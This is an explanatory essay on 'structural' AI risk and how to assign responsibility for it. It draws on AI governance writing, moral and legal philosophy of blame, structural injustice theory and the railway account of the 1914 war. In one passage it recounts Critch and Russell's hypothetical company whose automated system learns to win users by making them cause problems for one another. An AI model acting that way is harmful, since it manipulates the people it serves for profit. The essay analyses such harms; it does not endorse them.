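# Who Was Responsible? Tracing the Decision Makers Behind Structural AI Harms

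## What does it mean to call an AI harm structural?

In the study of AI governance, structural risk is risk that arises because a technology changes people's incentives, or because existing incentives push people to use it dangerously. Researchers apply the term to arms races, job losses, the erosion of privacy and other harms that can occur even when nobody meant to hurt anyone and the machines worked as designed. The term also suggests that perhaps no executive, regulator or minister has to answer for a harm that came out of competition and incentives, though the researchers who introduced the idea claimed much less than that.

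Before 2019, people who wrote about the dangers of AI mostly divided them into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, such as forging a video of a politician or turning a drone into a self-guiding bomb. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the security-law site Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a person abused the technology or a system malfunctioned. Remedies then focus on that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment for culpable individuals.

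They proposed adding a structural perspective. Social scientists use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives within which people act, as opposed to "agency", which is what a particular person decides to do. Their first example was the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, European railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On this account, the trains contributed to the war while working as their builders intended, without anyone misusing them.

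### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed

Influence runs in two directions on their account. AI can change structure, putting pressure on decision makers, even competent and well-meaning ones, to make costly or risky choices. They gave five examples:

- Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps states to track missiles and submarines, a government may fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis. The fighting itself need not involve AI at all.
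- If AI helps hackers to attack more than it helps defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks pre-emptively.
- If AI brings increasing returns to scale, it favours big companies and markets drift towards monopoly.
- If AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour, workers lose their jobs.
- If AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell, privacy erodes.

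Structure can also affect how people build and use AI. Their examples were Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 and autonomous weapons. They said that before the crash, Uber engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake. On weapons, they quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they operated at machine speed.

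These are illustrations rather than case studies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe spent a paragraph on the nuclear scenario and added that its plausibility "remains to be seen". They covered markets, jobs and privacy in one sentence, with a mechanism in brackets for each. The article does not show that any of those harms had happened, or that nobody could have stopped them.

In discussing the five examples in which AI changes structure, they wrote that society could suffer "even if no accidents take place and no one obviously misuses the technology". The word "obviously" leaves room for less visible misuse, and a parenthesis in the same sentence allows that crisis escalation or privacy erosion could also be malicious. They claim only that harm can occur without a malicious actor, which leaves open whether there was one in a given case.

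Their other central claim is about how much one agent's behavior affects the risk. Policies against misuse or accidents assume that a single agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would "basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

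Suppose ten companies are each about to release a risky product, and the chance of serious harm is 90 per cent. If one company holds back, the other nine go ahead and the chance falls to 89 per cent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this kind of situation in mind. But the one-point difference doesn't show whether the ten companies knew of the danger or whether each had a decent alternative, which people usually want to know before they blame anybody. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim also doesn't cover a regulator who could have stopped all ten at once, because "one agent" in their sentence means one agent among many in the same position.

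They did not say that nobody is ever to blame, and some of their own material suggests that particular people can be. They wrote that governments often relieve structural pressure through legislatures, agencies and courts, and that the biggest obstacle at home tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Those resources depend on the people who set regulators' budgets. The Uber example also fits the avalanche comparison poorly. By their account, the car detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to have prevented the crash, so one different decision would have saved that life. The pressure was still structural, and it might have produced another crash at another company.

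### How the stronger reading arose

*AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides from the same year, lists "unclear responsibility" among eight structural sources of risk, alongside diffuse harms and competitive incentives. On that list, confusion over who is responsible is itself a source of danger. Someone might be able to fix it, and its presence does not show that no one was responsible.

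Dafoe (2020) went further in the essay *AI Governance*. He wrote that misuse and accidents both place responsibility on a person or group who could have averted the harm. He contrasted these with cases where we find it hard to blame "any one individual or group for negligence or malign intent", and his examples were the combustion engine, urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. In the next sentence he returned to the 2019 point that it is harder to see a single agent whose behaviour we could change to avert the harm. He presented the two claims together, as though one implied the other. His wording is still careful, because several groups could be at fault even if it is hard to fault any one of them.

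The plainest statement of the stronger reading came in a comment on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by David Krueger (2023) on the forum LessWrong. Krueger objected to sorting existential risks from AI ("x-risk", chiefly human extinction) into accidents and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when a company deploys a product, "accident" sounds to him like an accusation, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural", by contrast, felt to him like "no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Shah was describing in a couple of sentences how the word sounds to him, not proposing a definition.

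Two years later, the same idea appeared in a formal Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). A diagram in the paper describes structural risks as harms from interactions among many agents "where no single agent is at fault". The main text defines them as harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. A harm can easily meet the second definition without meeting the first. If five companies all conceal the same known defect, correcting one of them leaves the public almost as exposed as before, but all five are at fault.

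Shah and colleagues add that structural risks cover harms that no human or AI intends, with causes spread over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". People should be suspicious of excuses for such harms, because years of warning give those in charge more chances to learn of a harm and act on it.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses similar language about whole organisations. It argues that AI developers may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. Drift does not obviously rule out negligence, since a board that lets its organisation drift may be negligent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, leaves more room for choice in its treatment of competition. The experts judged the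 severity of each risk, including racing between developers or states, under one scenario in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and another in which they adopt pragmatic mitigations. Comparing these scenarios makes sense only if organisations and governments could do either.

### Perspective or category

The term "structural" is confusing partly because it began as a way of looking at risks and came to be used as a category for some of them. *Thinking About Risks From AI* presents structure as a perspective that complements those of accidents and misuse, and applies it to the Uber crash, which at first looks like a plain accident. In the 2022 forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke, a governance researcher, working with Jess Whittlestone, tried to keep the term to that meaning. They wrote that taking a structural perspective means examining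 how incentives make people, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to act in ways that end in harm. Anyone can examine any risk this way, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk "is structural". One can still ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk, or how much changing them would help compared with some other measure.

Clarke and Whittlestone found it hard to draw boundaries around structural risks as a separate class. They counted the Uber crash as a risk with structural causes and also, in part, as an accident. When developers publish a language model to benefit their reputations and someone else uses it for mass misinformation, the case has structural causes and is also misuse. Some cases, such as when AI makes surveillance more rewarding, need not involve malice or incompetence. They accepted that a writer could define a class of risks in which structural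 causes are especially important, as long as the writer made this clear and accepted that its boundaries would be vague.

This version of the avalanche analogy differs a little from the original. Many hikers might set off the slide, so stopping one achieves little, and a sensible authority looks at how steep the hiking trails are. The mountain is natural, but a planner may have routed the trail across it, so the comparison works for AI only if we also ask which of the structural conditions people created.

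Other writers treat structural risks as a separate category. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) described systemic risks as those that stem from neither accidents nor malicious use, although it argued that structural policies should complement policies aimed at individual agents. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) divides risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, and calls a risk structural only when the system operates as intended and its operator does not seek to cause harm. Kyle Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls structural risks "a distinct category", yet also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He divides structural risks into those that originate in society, those that originate in an AI system, and feedback loops between the two.

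Using "structural" as a category of harm confuses questions of responsibility more than using it as a perspective on harms. A reader who sees a harm listed as structural, with misuse and accidents listed separately, will naturally infer that nobody misbehaved and nobody was careless. But whoever classified the harm may have looked only at the operator, and not at the executive who set the operator's targets.

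### The quarrel over words

Krueger argued that both of the older terms are misleading. Calling a harm an "accident" absolves the people who research, develop and deploy the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He instead expected reckless or negligent deployment by people willing to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He also thought that the large majority of extinction risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". One of the idea's firmest supporters therefore saw no conflict between calling AI risk structural and accusing developers of negligence.

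Several readers disputed his account of "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear failure, assigned lots of blame, and that nobody took the word "accident" in its name to mean that no one was at fault. John Wentworth associated the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated, and took this to be normal usage in engineering. Olivier Coutu, however, reported that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that the driver could not have seen the crash coming. Rob Bensinger saw a drawback in blunter substitutes such as "recklessness risk", because a researcher who does not feel reckless at work may conclude that he is not responsible.

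Shah's remark applied the charge to the word "structural" itself. Krueger called it a good point and granted that there was a rhetorical case against the word, but he still thought it often described reality better. He worried that without it people would conclude that developers merely needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less so. That is a fair reason to keep the term, but it doesn't support the idea that incentives excuse the people who gave in to them.

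A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post borrows five grades of culpability from law: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knew there was a chance of harm; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know. The grades depend on what someone wanted and knew. Incentives are not a separate grade, because a strong incentive can lie behind any of the five. The commenter objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because they found it hard to imagine that the engineers did not realise the risk. One of the post's authors largely agreed, and now thought the useful point was that malice, incompetence and incentives usually mix.

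### Sorting risks by accountability

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify harms to society at large by whose actions led to them. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, was primarily accountable for creating the technology, they call the case diffusion of responsibility. If there was such a group, the category depends on what its members expected and intended. The result is "bigger than expected" if they did not expect a major impact, and "worse than expected" if they expected a major impact but not a substantial risk. If they anticipated harm but did not intend it, the category is "willful indifference". Critch and Russell divide deliberate harm into weapons made by criminals and weapons made by states.

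Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article as a source for diffusion of responsibility. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. For wilful indifference, they invent a company whose automated testing learns to win users by making them cause problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy.

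The pursuit of profit drives both cases, but blame differs sharply between them because it depends on whether an identifiable group was in charge and whether that group knew about the harm. Calling both simply "structural" hides this difference. Critch and Russell also add companies to a history that Dafoe had told without them. They observe that fossil fuels have been hard to shut down or even regulate because oil companies interfered with regulation in many jurisdictions.

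The scheme's first question is weak because its answer depends on where the analyst draws the line. Ten rival companies can be treated as ten unified groups or as one diffuse industry, and an analyst who chooses the industry never reaches the question of what any of the companies knew. The scheme also classifies only the creators of a technology. It has no place for a legislature that had the power to act and chose not to, even though attempts at oversight fall short in both of the fictional stories that Critch and Russell tell about diffuse responsibility.

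## What would show that a particular person or body was responsible?

"Who was responsible for a harm?" can mean who caused it, whose job it was to prevent it, who must pay damages for it, or who deserves blame. These questions often have different answers, and people arguing about structural harm tend to switch from one question to another.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) reduce all claims about responsibility to the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual, or an institution such as a company or regulator. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. The paper distinguishes four senses of "is responsible for", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

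Suppose that a delivery company's route-planning software sets schedules that drivers can meet only by speeding, and a speeding driver kills a cyclist.

- Causal responsibility means being a cause, though not necessarily the main one. The York group suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The software, the driver and the operations director who set the delivery targets could all qualify.
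- Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The director may have a duty to keep schedules safe, and a transport regulator may have a duty to inspect them.
- Legal liability means being open to punishment or a claim for compensation. To prove negligence in a common-law country, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The company may also have to pay for its driver's negligence.
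- Moral responsibility has two levels. An outcome is attributable to people who helped to cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Others may fairly blame them if they also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

Under this scheme, software can be a cause but cannot be legally or morally responsible. If an algorithm set the schedule, the next question is therefore who chose the algorithm and its targets. Porter and colleagues also warn that the nearest human operator is often blamed because they are the most visible person in the chain and the easiest to sue, while people further up escape blame.

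Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve blame apart from its members. The York paper treats institutions as moral agents only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members. An earlier doctoral thesis, Porter (2021), *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, denied that companies can be morally responsible at all, because only their members understand what the company is doing. On either view, blame for a board's vote must fall on the people who voted. A minute recording that "the board approved" supports a finding about the board, but an investigator needs other evidence to show how any one director voted.

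### The four tests and the evidence for them

The conditions for fair blame lead to four tests: whether the person or body made an identifiable decision, knew the risk, had a workable alternative, and would have reduced the harm by choosing it.

A decision is a choice made at a roughly known time by someone with the authority to choose otherwise. Choosing to leave things alone counts. Board minutes, signed approvals, budgets, legislative votes and testimony about who approved what are good evidence. A job title is not enough, since the delivery company's chief executive may never have seen the targets. A statement such as "The industry moved towards faster delivery" doesn't identify a decision.

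The evidence must usually show that the person who made the decision knew of the risk. A memo warning that drivers are speeding is strong evidence against an operations director who replied to it, but weak evidence against a chief executive who never received it. A general awareness that roads are dangerous proves little about either of them. But as Porter notes, ignorance does not excuse someone who is responsible for being ignorant. A director who told staff to stop sending accident reports could not use the lack of reports as a defence.

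Showing what someone should have known takes a different kind of evidence. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) explains that courts in complex negligence cases may use industry standards, expert evidence and published guidance. Makers of safety-critical systems usually write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, which may help them as defendants by showing that they looked diligently for hazards. But engineers have reached little agreement on what good practice is for machine learning, so "should have known" is harder to establish for a learned image classifier than for a conventional part.

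An alternative was workable if it was available at the time at a bearable cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, yet few people would blame him for not acting. Their measure of blame therefore multiplies the difference a person made by (N − extra cost)/N. The extra cost is how much more the better option would have cost the person, and N is a number higher than the cost of any option. A higher N gives cost less weight. If N is 100, blame falls by a tenth when the safer option costs 10 units more, and by nine tenths when it costs 90 more. They concede that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, so the formula cannot settle how much lost profit excuses a company. It does treat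 competitive pressure as a cost to estimate and weigh, so a company cannot cite that pressure as proof that it had no choice.

Good evidence that decision makers had a safer alternative includes a proposal that managers considered and rejected, an engineer's estimate of the alternative's cost, and a competitor that took the safer course and stayed in business. A remedy invented years later isn't evidence that they had an alternative at the time.

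Some philosophers deny that people must have had an alternative to be blamed. Porter describes a type of case, devised by Harry Frankfurt, in which a man decides to shoot someone. Without his knowledge, an outsider has planted a device in his brain that would force him to shoot if he wavered, but he doesn't waver. He could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems blameworthy. Similarly, an executive might gladly approve a dangerous product that the controlling shareholder would have forced through anyway. Requiring an alternative would excuse some of these people, but that is probably the better error to make when the people concerned are real and often living.

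Finally, there must be evidence that the alternative would have reduced the harm in question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can pull a lever when six people are about to die. Pulling it cuts the sixth person's risk of death from 100 to 20 per cent and does nothing for the other five. Someone who doesn't pull it is partly to blame for the sixth death but not for the other five. Likewise, an executive may have rejected a better policy that would not have prevented the harm people complain about. The best evidence comes from places or periods in which someone chose differently, or from an official reconstruction of the event. The fact that harm followed a decision is poor evidence that a different decision would have reduced it.

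The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of document. Courts and official inquiries test evidence before they make findings, although a higher court may reverse a ruling. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement usually leaves them undecided. Testimony under oath is stronger evidence than a press interview, but witnesses still have reasons to protect themselves. An internal message shows what its author thought that day, which may not be what the company decided.

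### If a rival would have done it anyway

People accused of a harm often reply that somebody else would have done the same. Whether they were replaceable in this way affects how much difference they made. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define that difference as the probability of the harm given what the person did, minus its probability given the alternative, and they count negative results as zero.

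Suppose a company's act causes harm with probability h. If the company refrains, a rival does the same thing with probability r, again causing harm with probability h. If the rival also refrains, there is no harm. The probability of harm if the company refrains is therefore rh, so the company's act raises the probability of harm by h − rh, or h(1 − r).

With h at 20 per cent and r at 0.9, the company's restraint lowers the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, a difference of 2 percentage points. If a regulator makes a rule that cuts r to 0.2, the same restraint lowers the risk from 20 to 4 per cent, a difference of 16 points. The larger reduction requires both the rule and the restraint, because the risk stays at 20 per cent if the company goes ahead despite the rule, and falls by only 2 points if the company holds back without it.

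Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves a structural risk almost unchanged. In other words, r is often close to 1. But r depends partly on what regulators and legislatures do, so a high r may result from somebody's decision.

The formula assumes that the rival's act would be exactly as dangerous, that the rival acts only if the company holds back, and that the company's restraint does not itself affect r. Changing the first two assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

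| Assumption | Risk if the company acts | Risk if it refrains | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous rival, r = 0.9 | 20% | 18% | 2 points lower |
| Equally dangerous rival, r = 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 16 points lower |
| More careful rival (10% risk), r = 0.9 | 20% | 9% | 11 points lower |
| More reckless rival (30% risk), r = 0.9 | 20% | 27% | 7 points higher |
| Rival acts in any case, independent 20% risk | 36% | 20% | 16 points lower |

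The argument "better us than them" rests on the case of the more reckless rival. It works if the rival really is more dangerous and would step in. People most easily overlook the case in the last row, where a rival is going ahead regardless. A second company then adds a second chance of disaster, so its restraint matters far more than the simple formula suggests. The formula also ignores time. If restraint delays a harm by two years, a government has two more years to prepare.

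An executive's estimate of r deserves little weight, because the executive benefits if it is high. Rivals' product plans are better evidence, as is what rivals did the last time a company held back. It is also somewhat circular for every company in an industry to justify proceeding by the others' willingness to proceed. In the two-company case, if both held back, all 20 points would be removed.

### When a small difference does not excuse

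Ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, although any five of them could have moved it. No single person made a difference, since the other nine would still have moved the rock. Barry and Macdonald, whose example Jude Browne discusses in Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), hold that all ten can still be liable for the damage. On the York group's account of causation, each person counts as a cause because they belong to a group of five that was enough to move the rock but would not have been enough without them.

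In Andrea Sangiovanni's version of a case by Derek Parfit, also in Browne's chapter, fifty million people each flip a switch wired to a torture machine. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to the victim's pain, but together they cause agony. If each person knows about the wiring, "my switch changed nothing" sounds like a poor excuse.

On the opposing view, nobody is to blame for what would have happened anyway. This follows from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, even though their definition of a cause allows a person to cause something that would have happened anyway. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she does not. Suzy caused the bottle to shatter, but if she was sure that Billy would otherwise throw and hit it, her degree of blame is zero. However, the measure depends on what the person believed before acting.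 If Suzy had no idea that Billy was there, she cannot use him as an excuse afterwards, and the same applies to an executive who discovers only during a lawsuit that rivals had the same plan.

The opposing view makes some sense. An engineer who resigns in protest and is immediately replaced gives up a salary without protecting anyone, and it seems harsh to blame colleagues who stay. But if the view is applied to each of the ten pushers separately, it clears all of them of something they did together. Another formal paper, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), avoids this problem by assessing groups. It defines a coalition as blameworthy for an outcome if the coalition had a strategy that would have prevented it. The ten pushers had such a strategy, because six of them could have stepped back.

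Blaming a group leaves open how much blame each member deserves. It is reasonable to blame members less if their contribution made little difference to the harm, especially if refusing would have required a large sacrifice. It is also reasonable to keep blaming people who knowingly contributed when they could have refused with little sacrifice or organised a joint refusal. A government deciding whose behaviour to try to change should still go by how much difference each member made.

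### Young and McKeown on structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people have a responsibility to address some harms even when no one's blame matches the scale of the harm. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005), she defines structural injustice as a situation in which the combined actions of people and institutions put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while others gain power or abundance. It arises as many parties pursue their own goals "within given institutional rules and accepted norms".

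Young's main example is the sweatshop. She cites research that the retailer J.C. Penney contracted with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Big retailers rarely own the factories, and factory owners say competitors would undercut them if they paid more. Young thinks the owners often have a point. She therefore distinguishes a liability model of responsibility, which is used to identify those at fault for a past harm, from a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, including shoppers, shares a responsibility to help change it. The others still have this responsibility when one party is found guilty. Young also uses the model to question conditions that people accept as normal, such as fierce price competition. The responsibility is mainly for improving the future, and people can meet it only by acting together.

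Young saw a place for blame. She wrote that factory managers who break labour law ought to be punished, and that American governments have no excuse for failing to enforce labour standards. She also held that people with more power over a process bear more responsibility for it. But she worried that, in practice, blame makes reform harder to organise, because people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse.

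But she also wrote that it is usually inappropriate to blame powerful parties who are far removed from the victims, and this seems too generous. A retail executive who sets the price, knows what it means for the factory and could pay more is not in the same position as a shopper. McKeown's chapter in the 2024 collection tries to correct this. Maeve McKeown argues that Young paid too little attention to power, and divides structural injustice into three kinds:

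- It is pure when nobody intended or could have foreseen the injustice and nobody has the capacity to remedy it.
- It is avoidable when the injustice is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but fail to.
- It is deliberate when powerful agents who could remedy the injustice keep it going because they benefit from it.

Young treated homelessness and insecure housing as an outcome of many people's ordinary choices. McKeown calls this injustice avoidable, drawing on Matthew Desmond's research on eviction in the United States. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have lawyers and 90 per cent of tenants do not. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. This is useful evidence of a workable alternative, although the percentage alone does not show how many of those tenants would have kept their homes without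 a lawyer. McKeown doubts that there are any pure cases of structural injustice, and suggests climate change only as a possible one.

Of the four tests, avoidable injustice requires foreseeability and an alternative, while deliberate injustice also requires intent. The intent requirement is the weak point. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown leaves intention under-analysed and never defines injustice. This matters in the housing case, where McKeown grants that landlords profit from high rents and not from homelessness itself. Someone who profits from a practice and accepts the harm it does as a side effect may deserve severe blame without having wanted that harm.

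Browne defends a stricter reading of Young, on which structural injustice is by definition untraceable. If investigators can connect a harm to particular wrongdoers, whether there are ten of them or fifty million, the harm is a matter of liability. On this reading, nobody is entitled to call a harm structural before trying to trace it, because only the attempt can show that it is untraceable.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, apply McKeown's division to benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers use to compare their systems. They argue that the race for high scores marginalises smaller laboratories and less-studied languages. They judge this to be avoidable rather than pure structural injustice, because the harms are now foreseeable and influential companies could change the system, even though no one created the race and most researchers mean well. They also identify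 particular decisions within the race. By their account, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI, and the two agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. The two organisations could plainly have disclosed the funding. The broader conclusion that the injustice is avoidable is less secure, because Branford and Kraft do not estimate how much the race would change if one large laboratory withdrew.

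### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, while writing about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson held that individuals, not only the organisation, can still be to blame. As Porter explains, he argued that a person's moral responsibility is not proportional to their causal contribution. It also depends on how much control they had and whether they could have changed the organisation's procedures. For example, a manager who added one signature out of thirty may deserve more blame than the clerk who did most of the work.

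Porter separates several difficulties that go under this name. Sometimes investigators cannot find out who did what. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that someone can still be responsible even when it is unclear who. In other cases the organisation as a whole has knowledge that no individual has. At the delivery company, depot staff might know that drivers speed and the software team might know that the schedules have no slack, while nobody puts the two together. Each group then has a partial excuse. But someone designed the reporting lines, and an investigator can apply the four tests to that decision as well.

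Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing, one of which is many hands. A second is bugs, which developers treat as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault. Ryan and colleagues accept that some bugs always remain, but point out that makers of safety-critical systems have standard methods for reducing them and should be able to show they used those methods. A third is blaming the computer itself, which the York scheme rules out. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company keeps its property rights in software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does.

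Thompson later applied his idea to the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. Ryan and colleagues report that he saw some people unfairly escaping blame and others taking it. He proposed creating extra oversight bodies and dividing conflicting responsibilities between different organisations. Both remedies make the next investigation easier because they establish in advance who is responsible for objecting.

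### Hindsight and missing documents

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose a company releases a hundred products, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent. If one happens, investigators find a memo in which an engineer warned about that product, and the managers look reckless. But there may be ninety-nine similar memos about products that caused no trouble, and nobody has a reason to read them.

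The managers may still have been reckless, because 1 per cent is a high risk if many people could die. But the judgement should rest on what they knew and what was at stake when they approved the product. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this in their measure by using probabilities from before the act. An investigator can set aside documents written after the harm and check how often the same engineer raised false alarms.

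The other bias comes from how documents reach the public. Companies seldom publish their internal messages, and many become public only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. Claimants' lawyers then quote the most damaging lines, sometimes without the replies. A company that has been sued can therefore seem to have known much more than a competitor that behaved the same way but was never sued.

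Some harms also produce few lawsuits. Workers who never get hired because a machine does the job may not know whom to sue, and governments can keep military decisions secret. Here, the lack of incriminating messages is weak evidence that nobody knew. An official inquiry with the power to demand documents would provide better evidence, and without one, the knowledge test should be treated as unresolved.

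## Did railway timetables cause a war that nobody chose?

The First World War, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to introduce structural risk, is a good first case for the four tests because historians have studied and debated the governments' papers for a century. The crisis began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with Germany's backing, declared war on it a month later. Russia supported Serbia, and France supported Russia. By the end of 4 August, Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

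### How armies mobilised by rail

To mobilise, a government called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by train with their horses, guns and supplies. Paul Ham reports in *War by train timetable* that planners thought the German army would need 20,800 trains. Each train needed a route, a departure time and a place to unload, so changing one train's schedule could delay many others. In Germany the army controlled the railways. In her popular history *The Guns of August* (1962), quoted at length on the website Weapons and Warfare, Barbara Tuchman writes that every line had a staff officer and that nobody could lay track without the General Staff's permission.

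*Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) traces the German plan to a memorandum that Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, wrote for his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, in December 1905. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Schlieffen proposed to send the army through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising, and then turn the troops east against Russia. He planned each day's destination in advance. Moltke dropped the route through the Netherlands so that Germany could still trade through the country if blockaded. The route through Belgium was now narrower, and the army had to seize the fortress of Liège almost as soon as war began, which left diplomats less time.

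The plan could work only if Germany was ready well before Russia. If German leaders waited while Russia prepared, they would have to divide their army between east and west and give up hope of a quick victory over France. So a Russian mobilisation, even one intended only as a warning to Austria-Hungary, put pressure on Germany to mobilise too, and for Germany that meant invading Belgium and attacking France.

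### Taylor's case for war by timetable

Bruno Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* opens with the British historian A. J. P. Taylor's conclusion that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) faulted the great powers' war plans, especially Germany's, all of which depended on railways. "The deterrent failed to deter," Taylor wrote of 1914, adding that readers could find a contemporary moral in this if they liked.

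Taylor had earlier placed more blame on the statesmen. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes his earlier study of European diplomacy, in which he blamed the incompetence of the Kaiser and his chancellor and the aggressive ambitions of German generals.

The timetable argument doesn't easily explain why everyone was in such a hurry. Van Evera (1984) points out that railways, like machine guns and barbed wire, had given defenders a large and growing advantage, yet Europeans came to believe that attackers would win quickly. If so, the pressure to move first came less from the trains than from generals' beliefs about attack. German commanders disagreed about how long a war would last, but Stein shows that they agreed on the need for a powerful offensive.

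Earlier crises are also hard to reconcile with the timetable explanation. The moderator of *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a historians' discussion from Cambridge University Press, remarked that governments had managed previous Balkan crises without a general war. In November 1912, for example, Russia's war minister pressed for military measures that the prime minister thought might well lead to war. The prime minister objected, and no general war followed. Armies depended on railway timetables then too, so the timetables help explain why any crisis was dangerous, but not why the 1914 crisis ended in a general war.

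### Three accounts of July 1914

Historians disagree about who deserves most of the blame, and much depends on the order of events:

- On 24 and 25 July, Russian ministers agreed on secret preparations that would let their army mobilise faster.
- On 29 July, Russia ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, and proposed mediation.
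- At 3 a.m. on 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation.
- On 1 August, France and Germany mobilised, and Germany declared war on Russia. It declared war on France two days later.

The German historian Fritz Fischer held that Germany was mainly responsible for the war. He argued that German leaders wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming in about 1917, and that the regime's instability at home made them more aggressive. He thought that Bethmann let Russia mobilise first so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves, and that Germany would have gone to war even if Russia had not mobilised. Good evidence supports some of this. In December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better", and Bethmann admitted in 1918 that the war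 had been "in a certain sense" preventive.

Marc Trachtenberg disputes Fischer's verdict on Germany, but he doesn't accept that railway timetables forced statesmen into war. He observes that such claims always appealed to people because they tended to let political leaders "off the hook". His essay is the main piece in *New Light on 1914?* by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), a debate among historians and political scientists.

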